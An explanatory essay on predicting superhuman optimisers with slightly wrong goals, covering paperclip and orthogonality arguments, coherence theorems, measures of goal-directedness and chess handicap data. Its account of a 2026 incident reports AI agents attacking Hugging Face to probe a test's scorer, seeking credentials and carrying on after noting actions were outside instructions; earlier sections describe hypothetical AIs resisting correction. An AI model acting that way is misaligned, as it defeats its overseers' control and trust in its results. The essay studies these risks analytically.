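# Reasoning about superhuman optimisers whose goals are only partly known

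## What a superhuman optimiser is and how its goal can be slightly wrong

An optimiser is a system whose choices push the world towards outcomes that rank high on some goal. A chess program is a modest example. Its goal is to win, and it chooses moves that make winning more likely. A superhuman optimiser would pursue its goal far better than any person could, perhaps across most of what people do. Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have worried about such systems since about 1960, largely because a system's goal might resemble what people want without quite matching it. Risk analysts would like to say something useful about such a system before anyone builds it, or at least before anyone has to rely on it.

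### The terms, in one example

In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network (a program that learns from feedback) that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper, and the robot began driving backwards.

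The robot here is the agent, the thing that chooses. An outcome is one complete way the cleaning might go, scratched table legs included. A policy is a rule that settles what the agent does in each situation, such as "drive fast, forwards". A utility function gives every outcome a number, higher for better. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the policy π with the largest value of

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) · U(o)

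where the sum runs over all outcomes o, P(o | π) is the probability of the outcome under that policy, and U(o) is its number.

The true goal is what the programmer wants, which is a robot that drives quickly without hitting the furniture. The proxy goal is what the robot pursues, which is similar but ignores knocks to the robot's back. In an invented example, the proxy gives one point for each metre driven in a minute and takes off ten for each knock on the front bumper, while the true goal takes off ten for any knock, front or back. Driving fast covers 20 metres with three knocks, and driving slowly covers 5 metres with none.

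| Policy | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Fast, forwards | −10 | −10 |
| Slow, forwards | 5 | 5 |
| Fast, backwards | 20 | −10 |

A robot that never discovers reversing will move slowly around the flat, and its owner will be fairly content. If it searches a bit better, it will find reversing, the policy in the bottom row, which earns a top score and wrecks the furniture. Optimisation pressure is how strongly a system concentrates its choices on the outcomes its goal ranks highest. A robot under no pressure would use the three policies equally often and average −5 on the true goal, while one under full pressure would reverse every time and get −10.

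The story is funny because the owner can see what has gone wrong and switch the system off. The capability gap, meaning how much better a system is than its overseers at the task in question, is still in his favour. The hard cases are those in which the system is more capable than its overseers.

### From Wiener to the paperclips

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) discussed checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. He was concerned with the speed of machines as much as their cleverness, because a machine may finish its task before anyone understands its method well enough to correct it. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.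 He also imagined a machine that learns war from war games and wins on points at the cost of national survival. Wiener compared these cases to stories in which magic grants wishes literally, such as "The Monkey's Paw", where a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. He concluded that people who start a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

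Unlike Wiener, the British mathematician Irving John Good assumed a machine cleverer than people in general. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent" machine, meaning one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines. Good thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo has noted that discussions of artificial intelligence rarely leave out Good's argument, and the part that matters here is his condition that the machine be docile.

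The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known example in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he warned against assuming that artificial minds would have human motives. A superintelligence, he wrote, could have as its sole goal "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". Later in the paper, a well-meaning team creates such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine starts turning "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space into paperclip manufacturing facilities".

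The paperclip maximiser is indifferent to people rather than malicious. Its goal gives no weight, for or against, to what they value, and in the story people die because the machine has a use for the resources they live on. It resists correction because with a different goal it would make fewer paperclips, which is a loss by its current goal. Nearly any final goal gives a similar reason to stay switched on and gather resources. The Alignment Forum wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* says that paperclips suit the example because nobody is likely to build such a machine and nobody has strong feelings about paperclips, as they would about curing cancer.

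The paperclip example is a poor forecast, and probably nobody meant it as one. Jeff Kaufman, who collected the standard stories in *Examples of Superintelligence Risk* (2017), reported that he had never found one where he could say "yes, I see how that could happen", and he was "pretty sure" that Bostrom's was not intended to be realistic. His complaint is fair against anyone who offers paperclips as a scenario, since critics will ask why anybody would build that. But the example only has to be possible to serve as a counterexample to the inference from "very intelligent" to "has decent aims".

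The paperclip goal is also wholly foreign to what people want, rather than slightly wrong. The wiki's cancer variant is closer to the usual worry. In it, an optimiser told to eliminate cancer could do so by vaporising every human being. That goal is good but leaves out the rest of what people care about. Whether so small an error must do so much harm is a further question.

### Intelligence and final goals

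The example rests on the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) set out in full in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that, in principle, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains unless they fall on a Tuesday, and who would choose great suffering on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on a Wednesday. This man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. So a philosopher who holds that any fully rational being would grasp the moral truth and act on it can agree with Bostrom so far. She only has to accept that a system could lack that sort of rationality and still be very good at achieving its goals.

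Bostrom lists some small exceptions to the thesis. A very dim system could not hold a very complicated goal because it would lack the memory, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that a possible combination of intelligence and goal may still be hard to build, so the thesis does not imply that designers could load a goal of their choosing into a superintelligence.

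Programmers tend to find all this obvious, and Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains why in his talk *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). He sketches an agent as a scoring function, a predictor that estimates how each action would score, and a search for actions that score well. Replacing the scoring function leaves the predictor and the search as good as they were. One could write a program that abandons its goal as unworthy once it becomes clever enough, but one could equally write a program that never does. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, on which superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical constructions such as AIXI (a mathematical ideal that no real computer could run) and as physically possible machines.

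These arguments are about what can exist. A critic can accept all of them and still think that, in practice, building a superhuman reasoner would tend to produce one that recognises that some goals are not worth having. The orthogonality thesis does not rule that out, because it assigns no probabilities to goals. It does mean that we cannot assume a highly intelligent system will have good goals, so analysts still have to find out what goals real design and training produce.

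### Two routes to a wrong goal

Designers may write down or reward the wrong thing, which is called misspecification. The Roomba is one example. Soares uses another, the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which Mickey Mouse sets to filling a cauldron. The broom's score depends only on whether the cauldron is full and leaves out everything else Mickey cares about, such as a dry floor. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who explains that a system optimising over n variables, with an objective that depends on only k of them, will often push the others to extreme values. It will accept any loss on the unscored variables, however large, for even a tiny gain on the scored ones. If people care about one of the unscored variables, the solution may be dreadful.

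Patching the score is harder than it sounds. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* describes an imaginary device, the Outcome Pump, which resets time until it gets a future that scores well on a function the user has defined. The device has a regret button, and any future in which the user presses it gets a very low score. When the user sees his wish going wrong and reaches for the button, a burning beam crushes him before he can press it, so the future still scores very well.

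Misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the designers reward the right thing but training produces a system that pursues something else that went along with it in training. Mitchell's column gives a small example, a program that learned to sort images into classes. Its results looked suspiciously good, and a researcher found that it was ignoring the pictures and going by how long each file took to open, which differed slightly between classes because they were stored in different databases. The program was scored on correct labels, as it should have been. An image classifier hardly has a goal in the full sense, but the same thing can happen to a system that does. Soares expects that, by default, training a black box hard on some objective will yield a goal that tracks the objective closely in the training environment but departs from it sharply in some new ones. His evidence is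 human evolution, which selected only for genetic fitness but produced people who use birth control.

An overseer who watches the score during training will see nothing wrong in either case. Later, the Roomba's score stays high while the owner's furniture is damaged, whereas the classifier's score would collapse as soon as somebody moved the files. A better scoring rule would therefore fix the Roomba's fault but not the classifier's.

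People have read the paperclip story in two ways. On the usual reading, somebody asked for paperclips. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry, Yudkowsky was the first to mention the story, on a mailing list, and later said he had meant the other reading, in which the designers aim at something else and the machine's internal processes settle on a goal that looks arbitrary to people. Bostrom's 2003 text, in which a team makes a mistake with the goal system, fits the usual reading better.

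### Would it not know what was meant?

Many people at first think that a machine stupid enough to misread a request so badly could not be clever enough to be dangerous. This objection has some merit. *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) observes that human wishes always leave things out. People cope because a competent listener fills the gaps from context or asks, and a superhuman system should be better at filling them than any human listener.

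A superhuman optimiser probably would understand what people meant, but understanding a wish is different from being moved by it. In the formula above, the agent's knowledge of people goes into P, its predictions, while its goal is in U. If the Roomba understood its owner perfectly, including how he will feel about the table legs, the bottom row of the table would still read 20, and reversing would still be the best policy by the robot's own score. A competent swindler similarly knows exactly what his victims want and uses the knowledge against them. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom expects a superintelligence to reason about ethics better than people do, in so far as ethics is a matter of reasoning, and he suggests asking one to work out the real intention behind a request. He still makes the designers responsible for choosing its original motives, because a machine has to care about the real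 intention before it will act on the answer.

Designers could try to make the optimiser care about what they mean by writing "do what we mean" into its goal. Language models well short of superintelligence already interpret ordinary requests quite well, and developers can reward them for acting on the interpretation. This makes much weaker the old objection that designers must fix the goal while the system is still too simple to know what they mean. But the reward depends on somebody's judgement of whether the system did what was meant. That judgement is also a proxy, and training on it can go wrong by either route.

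Mitchell doubts that a generally intelligent machine's goals can be separated from its intelligence. *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (2019) discusses Russell's example of a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels by reducing the human population to zero. She objects that this machine is supposed to surpass people in general wisdom and social skill, and keep a computer's speed and precision, while lacking common sense. She expects instead that a generally intelligent machine would develop its goals along with its other abilities, inside human society, and that its pursuit of them would be "tempered by the common sense, values and social judgment" that general intelligence requires. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) supports this view with research on embodied cognition. The brain's systems for thinking are closely tied to those for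 sensing and moving, many abstract concepts rest on bodily ones, and emotions and supposedly irrational biases seem to help make human intelligence work. Mitchell argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure rationality separable from the body, emotions and biases.

Mitchell's argument is persuasive about human beings, and it is a good reason to distrust stories in which a genius follows instructions mechanically. It is weaker about machines, because its evidence comes from a single kind of mind, and Mitchell says she cannot prove the general claim. If she is right that goals develop through something like an upbringing, then nobody can simply insert the right goal either, and misgeneralisation becomes the main worry. Common sense also doesn't guarantee decent aims, since many people with emotions, a strong sense of self and excellent social judgement have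 done appalling things.

### The systems of late 2026

Bostrom's 2003 definition of superintelligence requires an intellect that "vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field". He excluded the chess computer Deep Blue as too narrow, and corporations as too loosely joined to count as one intellect. In 2019 Mitchell wrote that machines remained far below human level outside narrow domains such as chess and Go, and that general intelligence was "many decades, if not centuries" off. The first claim was fair at the time but no longer is. The leading systems of late 2026 match or beat specialists at much programming and at very hard mathematical problems with checkable answers. They work much faster than people, and their developers can run as many copies as they have computers for. They do not yet meet the "practically every field" part of the definition. People still choose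 the research questions and have to step in on many longer tasks, and "general wisdom" is hard even to test. The assumption of a large capability gap therefore holds for some tasks but not yet for all, so an analyst has to check it for the task at hand.

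## Deciding whether a system should be modelled as an optimiser

An analyst who knows that a system is an optimiser can predict a good deal about it from its goal alone. For example, the owner of the Roomba that learned to drive backwards might fit a second bumper at the rear. If the robot is still searching for whatever scores best, it will look for another way to keep its speed up, perhaps by scraping along the furniture on a side that has no bumper. If it has only learned a habit of reversing, it will keep reversing and hitting the new bumper. The difference matters to the owner because one patch may fix a habit, but an optimiser tends to find a way around each patch.

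Someone who wrongly models a system as an optimiser will expect persistence and cunning from a system that only repeats itself, and will build defences against plans that don't exist. If they instead mistake an optimiser for a set of habits, they will test it in familiar conditions, find it harmless, and be surprised by what it does when conditions change. The decision would be much easier if any sufficiently capable system had to be an optimiser, and there is a well-known argument that it does.

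### The money pump

The argument starts with a trader who owns painting A and has circular preferences. She prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C, each by enough to pay a penny for the swap. A dealer gives her B for A and a penny, then C for B and a penny, then A for C and a penny. She now has painting A again and is three pence poorer. Each swap seems worthwhile to her, but if she started with £10, she will have no money left after a thousand of them.

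In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved what follows when preferences are free of this fault and some related ones. Their theorem is about lotteries, meaning gambles that give each outcome some probability, and it has four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, it prefers L to N.
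- Continuity: if it prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good to it as M.
- Independence: if it prefers L to M, it also prefers a gamble with some chance of L to the same gamble with M in L's place.

An agent's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected U. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales. Suppose an agent prefers a holiday to a book and a book to nothing, and is indifferent between the book and a 30% chance of the holiday. If the holiday has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, the book must have utility 0.3. The agent must then prefer a 50% chance of the holiday, which has expected utility 0.5, to the book.

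The proof is undisputed, but it shows only that preferences meeting certain conditions can be represented by numbers. Applying it to machines requires a further premise. The usual argument for such a premise, which Tarsney (2025) credits to Yudkowsky in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is that agents that do not maximise expected utility are open to sure losses, that optimisation processes such as training penalise those losses, and that any sufficiently optimised agent will therefore end up looking like an expected-utility maximiser. Tarsney bases his own analysis on expected-utility maximisers, but he calls that a substantive assumption and says he is sceptical of this argument for it.

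### What the critics deny

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that the conclusion is too easy to satisfy, because every behaviour maximises some utility function if an outcome can be a whole history of the world. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises the function that gives 1 to histories containing exactly those twitches and 0 to all others. So knowing that a system maximises expected utility doesn't by itself rule out any behaviour, and an analyst cannot infer from it that the system will gather resources or resist being switched off. Such predictions require the further assumption that the utility function is about something like money or paperclips, but whether the system has a goal of that sort was the original question.

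The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that an agent with incomplete preferences need not be open to sure losses. An agent might have no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, and still have none when £100 is added to the Paris salary, which shows that it isn't exactly indifferent between the two jobs. A dealer could try to move it from the better-paid Paris job to Rome, and then from Rome to the original Paris job, leaving it £100 worse off. The agent can prevent this by never taking an option worse than one it has already turned down. Having given up the better-paid Paris job, it refuses the original one and stays in Rome. It avoids the loss even though no utility function represents its preferences. The rule requires the agent to remember its past choices, whereas the agents in Tarsney's framework rank their options without regard to theirs.

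The philosopher Adam Bales has examined the argument that advanced AI will act as if it maximises expected utility because it will avoid exploitation, and he concludes that the argument fails. In practice, training can also penalise only losses that happen during training. A system with circular preferences loses nothing if it is never offered trades that exploit them, so training doesn't correct those preferences.

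The argument still seems to have some force for some systems. A trading program with circular preferences would soon go broke, and its developers would notice. So we can expect capable systems to waste little on the tasks their developers trained them for, particularly where rivals would profit from the waste. This is a much weaker claim than that they pursue one goal everywhere, so the analyst still has to examine the particular system.

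### Scoring a goal against a mechanism

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested that we may credit a thing with goals when doing so helps us predict it. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) borrows three of his examples. "It wants to reach the ground" is a poor account of a falling stone because it doesn't explain the curve of the stone's path, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "heat when the room is below the setting" and the goal "keep the room near the setting" are about equally simple. A mechanical description of a go-playing network is an enormous list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts well.

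Orseau and colleagues turned the comparison into a calculation. A triangle moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons, and an observer has two families of explanation for its path. A device reacts, so its next move depends only on its last move and on what is in front of it. That makes 24 possible situations, with four moves in each, and so about 10¹⁴ possible devices. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the best route, with occasional mistakes. The observer starts at even odds and works out how probable each family makes the path:

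P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / [P(path | agent) + P(path | device)]

The table shows four of the results. Each value is the negative logarithm of the path's probability, so a lower value means a better explanation, and each point lower multiplies the odds in that explanation's favour by about 2.7.

| Path of the triangle | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
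| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The direct route gives odds of about 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The clumsy route to the blue balloon gives odds of nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon is hard to reach and a reactive device would be unlikely to get there. A system can therefore pursue a goal quite badly and still be best described as having one.

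In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. The device explanation scored 64.49, where lower is better, and an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.14, so the triangle looked like a device. When the observer allowed for agents that occasionally switch goals, the agent explanation scored 30.30 for the same path, and the triangle looked like an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) goes further, arguing that there are in general many ways to interpret a given system as an agent, and that it is doubtful that agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. That may well be correct, but an analyst mostly needs predictions, and some interpretations predict much better than others.

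MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the two-way choice with a degree. In their example a mouse sees cheese to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. They ask how well "the mouse is after the cheese" predicts its moves, compared with blind guessing. Since a mouse may be after the cheese without being good at getting it, they consider every level of competence, and for each level they use the most random behaviour that would achieve it. In this simple case the measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, is

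MEG = max over β of E[log π_β(move) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of possible moves, E is the average over what the mouse really does, and π_β picks each move with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility). At β = 0 the model mouse moves at random, and at very high β it nearly always makes the best move.

For the 80% mouse, the best-fitting β also gives a prediction of 80%. The average log-probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a two-way choice, and one that chooses at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because missing it every time is unlikely to be an accident.

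In one experiment on a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues widened the target from one square to as many as four. The score for the true goal fell, because hitting a large target is weaker evidence of aim. The score also depends heavily on what the analyst measures. Every system that acts predictably gets the maximum score for "aiming" at its own actions, as with Shah's twitching robot, so MacDermott and colleagues see little point in scoring a language model on the text it outputs. If the analyst forgets to measure what the system is after, the score may be misleadingly low, so a low score shows a lack of evidence for a goal rather than evidence that there isn't one.

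Both methods rely on a system's behaviour in the conditions observed, where a habit and a goal can produce the same moves. Changing the conditions until the two would produce different moves helps to tell them apart. If someone blocks the mouse's usual corridor and it takes a longer way round to the cheese, its behaviour contradicts "it turns left at the wall" but is still consistent with "it wants the cheese".

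### Are language models' preferences consistent?

The most direct test of coherence in language models is close to the dealer's. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models pairs of these and made each model answer "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and several times over, and then fitted a model in which the utility of each outcome x is a bell curve with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The chance of preferring x to y is then

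P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. If the bell curves reproduce the model's answers well, its preferences come close to having a single underlying order.

Larger models gave more decisive answers and fewer circular ones. For the largest, the chance of a cycle among three randomly chosen outcomes fell below 1%, compared with 25% for coin-flipping. A dealer who tried to exploit circular preferences would therefore make very little money from these models. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in them "in a meaningful sense".

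Critics reply that preferences collected in this way are unstable, and change with the wording, the order of the options, and whether a model may decline to choose. The study partly addresses this by asking each question in both orders and pooling the answers, so that a preference for the letter A is not mistaken for a preference for the option it labels. But pooling also hides instability, because a model that always answers "A" appears indifferent when its choice depends entirely on the order of the options. A forced choice also cannot show whether a model would have had any preference without being made to choose.

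There is a larger gap between ranking outcomes and pursuing them. The test mostly records which outcomes models say they prefer, as single-letter answers. A model could have absorbed a fairly consistent ranking from human writing without ever acting on it. The result is evidence against the view that language models' stated preferences are just noise, but it provides little evidence about whether they are optimisers in the sense that matters here.

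### When models fail, do they fail in one direction?

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked at performance on tasks instead. They asked whether a model that does the wrong thing does the same wrong thing every time, as a system with a wrong goal would, or a different wrong thing each time. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average attempt lies from the target, and variance measures how widely the attempts scatter. Suppose one archer's two arrows land 2 cm and 4 cm to the right of the bullseye. Their average is 3 cm off, so the squared bias is 9, the variance is 1, and the total error is their sum, 10. A second archer's arrows land 3 cm to the left and 3 cm to the right, so the bias is 0 and the variance is 9. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0.1 for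 the first archer and 1 for the second.

They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each item. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more scattered their errors were. Difficulty explains part of that, since hard questions take longer. But even on the same question, longer attempts were more scattered than shorter ones, with about the same accuracy.

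Larger Qwen3 models were more consistent in their errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, variance made up a constant or growing share of the error as the models grew, though that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser that moves step by step to the minimum of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the optimiser's target sooner than they learned to move towards it reliably. On this evidence, Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

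This is good evidence against picturing the models of 2025 as tireless maximisers, but it has limits. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that is random, so a model that is right 99 times in 100 and wrong at random the other time scores 1 while being extremely effective. The 80% mouse also makes random mistakes while pursuing the cheese. The tasks also had known right answers, and Hägele and colleagues say they did not think the training objectives behind them were meaningfully wrong. They worry that where the objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. The study was not designed to measure this kind of bias, which is the problem in the Roomba example.

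The results also conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than the titles suggest. A system may rank outcomes consistently when it answers with a single letter and still act inconsistently over a task of several hours. Hägele and colleagues also reduced the scatter by averaging several answers from o4-mini. Variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and they expect other kinds of error correction to help. Averaging is seldom possible for a system acting in the world, because it usually cannot undo its actions.

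### Inferring a motive: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test at OpenAI took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done and why. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they judged that the agents' main aim seemed to be to understand how the test's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

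That judgement has to explain the agents' behaviour better than the alternatives do. The agents may have wanted solutions to their tasks, or they may have had no particular aim and joined because other agents were joining. An agent after solutions should lose interest once it is convinced that its task has none, an agent after the scorer would carry on, and an agent with no aim of its own would do whatever the others did.

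Part of the evidence is circumstantial. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and many of the agents had already decided that theirs was impossible, so they had little reason to look for a proper solution. The rest comes from the reasoning that agents wrote down as they worked. The investigators had an AI system tag the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, giving each agent every tag that seemed to fit. It tagged 97 as seeking access to the scorer or information about it, 89 as seeking a solution or records of other attempts, 66 as having a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials, 44 as exploring opportunistically, and 21 as helping other agents.

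One tag was applied to 97 agents and the other to 89. At least 86 agents must therefore have had both, so the tags barely separate the two explanations. The investigators' AI system also picked a primary motive for each agent, which separates them better. That motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for around 60% of agents, and solutions or other agents' records for roughly 30%. Wijk and colleagues add that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

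The investigators acknowledge that they had no time to inspect the tags closely. GPT-5.6 Sol did the tagging, and copies of it made up about 5% of the agents involved. Elsewhere in the investigation, it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. Written reasons can also be rationalisations, and many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them. More than 90% of the agents active on their shared message board during the attack joined in quickly, which is roughly what one would expect if they were following others.

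On balance, the scorer explanation is the best of the three, though the agents also seem to have followed each other a fair amount. The evidence supports saying that the scorer explanation is mainly right, but not much more. A better test would give fresh copies of the same model the solutions but no information about the scorer, and see whether they kept going. The investigators could not run this test because they had no access to the model that supplied about 95% of the agents.

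Presumably the agents valued knowledge of the scorer as a means to a passing mark, not for its own sake, but behaviour alone often cannot separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove a version of this: if a system can affect a later result only through some earlier state, it will look at least as goal-directed towards the earlier state as towards the result. "Each agent maximises its own mark" does not fit either, since some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. "Find out how the scorer works, and help the others find out" would have predicted the group's next actions better than either description.

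Groups of agents in the incident kept to shared projects for days, although the hot-mess finding implies that their errors should scatter more the longer they work. One likely reason is that they checked and repeated each other's results, a form of error correction that a model working alone does not have. So an analyst may need to model the group as an optimiser even when each member is somewhat incoherent.

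### Are current models well-intentioned?

Some people who work on alignment hold that today's models are, in practice, well-intentioned. They point out that developers keep applying more optimisation pressure and mostly get models that are better at doing what developers want. They add that the models' written reasoning is largely honest, and that when a model misbehaves in a test, it has often guessed, understandably, that its instructions called for it. On this view, a model that says something false is usually mistaken rather than lying.

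Other users of the same models disagree. They complain that the models invent exactly the quotations they had hoped to find, and suspect that training has rewarded looking helpful. Asking for the quotation thirty times and checking whether the errors lean one way would not settle the question, because a model that was only guessing would also produce something plausible. A useful test would require cases where the most likely answer is unwelcome to the user. If the errors still leaned towards what the user wanted, that would point to a proxy goal.

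The view can be tested, because it predicts that a well-intentioned model should stop once it understands that people do not want what it is doing. A model that wrote that an action was outside its instructions and then carried on would be strong evidence against the view, and many agents did this in the Hugging Face incident. Defenders can answer that most of these agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, in a test full of impossible tasks. That is a fair point about the products people use, although the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. The investigation did not cover whether the conduct was part of a wider pattern. If models did the same thing in ordinary work, after a plain instruction to stop, defenders could no longer give this answer.

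## Predicting an agent that chooses better than you do

An owner who decides that his Roomba is an optimiser still can't say how it will get around the next bumper, because if it searches better than he does, it may find a way he has missed. He can be fairly sure, though, that its score will stay high. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, names this kind of uncertainty after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. Vinge once tried to write about a human with artificially heightened intelligence, and the editor John Campbell replied: "Sorry—you can’t write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can't work out the moves of a character much cleverer than he is, although he can decide that the character wins.

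### Who wins, and by which moves

If you could predict every move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, you could play at least as well by making those moves. So a weaker player cannot predict all of its moves, but she can still predict with great confidence that it will beat her.

Chess ratings put a number on that confidence. In the Elo system, a player who leads by d rating points has

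expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Equal players expect 0.5 each. With a lead of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so the stronger player expects 1/1.1, or about 0.91. With a lead of 800 points she expects 1/1.01, or about 0.99. The calculation needs no knowledge of how she plays, only of how often she has beaten other people.

A player can be hard to predict without being strong. Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess opponent, RandomBlue. At each turn you estimate the probability that Deep Blue would make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks its move at random using those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is the same for both players, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. If RandomBlue makes a move to which you gave a 2% chance, it has probably blundered, and you expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue makes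 that move, it has rated the move above all the others, including the one you thought best, so you should expect to lose sooner.

The method works only if the observer knows what the agent is trying to achieve and the domain is rich enough for skill to matter. Noughts and crosses is too simple. Anyone who has learned the basic strategy can force a draw, so even a superhuman player would score only 0.5 against a careful ten-year-old who has learned it.

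### What a handicap is worth

The Elo formula also assumes that both sides start with the same pieces. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal played the engine Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces removed. His rating is about 1100 and Stockfish's is roughly 3549, so the formula gives him about one chance in 1.3 million of winning an ordinary game. When he removed Stockfish's queen, he lost only one game in ten. He avoided gross blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. By the usual piece values, he began with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, and once the bishops and knights were gone he had 27 to 18, which raised his lead from 30% to 50%. He and Stockfish were about even when he removed two bishops, but when he removed only a rook, he needed about fifty games to win one.

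Stockfish chooses its moves as if its opponent will reply perfectly, which is a poor way to play a lost position against somebody who makes mistakes. Developers working with Leela Chess Zero, another engine, have since built versions for playing at a handicap. The table shows how some of these versions have scored, with draws counted as half a point to each side.

| Human side | Missing from the engine's side | Pace for the human | Human score | Engine score |
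|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Navara, March 2024 | Knight | Fast | 7 | 3 |
| Awonder Liang, December 2024 | Knight | Fast | 4½ | 9½ |
| Joel Benjamin, January 2025 | Knight | Slow | 4½ | 3½ |
| Jerusalem tournament, November 2025 | Rook | Slow | 9 | 22 |
| Jeffery Xiong, 2026 | Queen, in return for a knight | Fast | 20 | 14 |

Navara and Liang are grandmasters with almost identical ratings. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), Navara faced a strong general-purpose network, while Liang faced one trained for handicap games. Nine months of development therefore made a comfortable handicap inadequate. Benjamin has a lower rating but did better than Liang because he had an hour per game plus 30 seconds per move, while the engine moved in a second or two. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025) quotes the result as two wins for Benjamin,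 one for the engine and five draws.

Extra time to think, like an extra rook, helps a weaker player against a stronger one. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers 31 slow games in which the engine, playing without a rook, scored 71% against players with an average rating of 2166. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a lead of 155 points, so the engine performed like a player rated 2321. In blitz games against grandmasters from the world's top fifty, the same handicap bot had performed at 2909. Slower play thus helped the human side by nearly 600 rating points. Even then, everyone who won at rook odds in Jerusalem played with at least 97% accuracy, as measured by another engine, and some players lost with over 90%.

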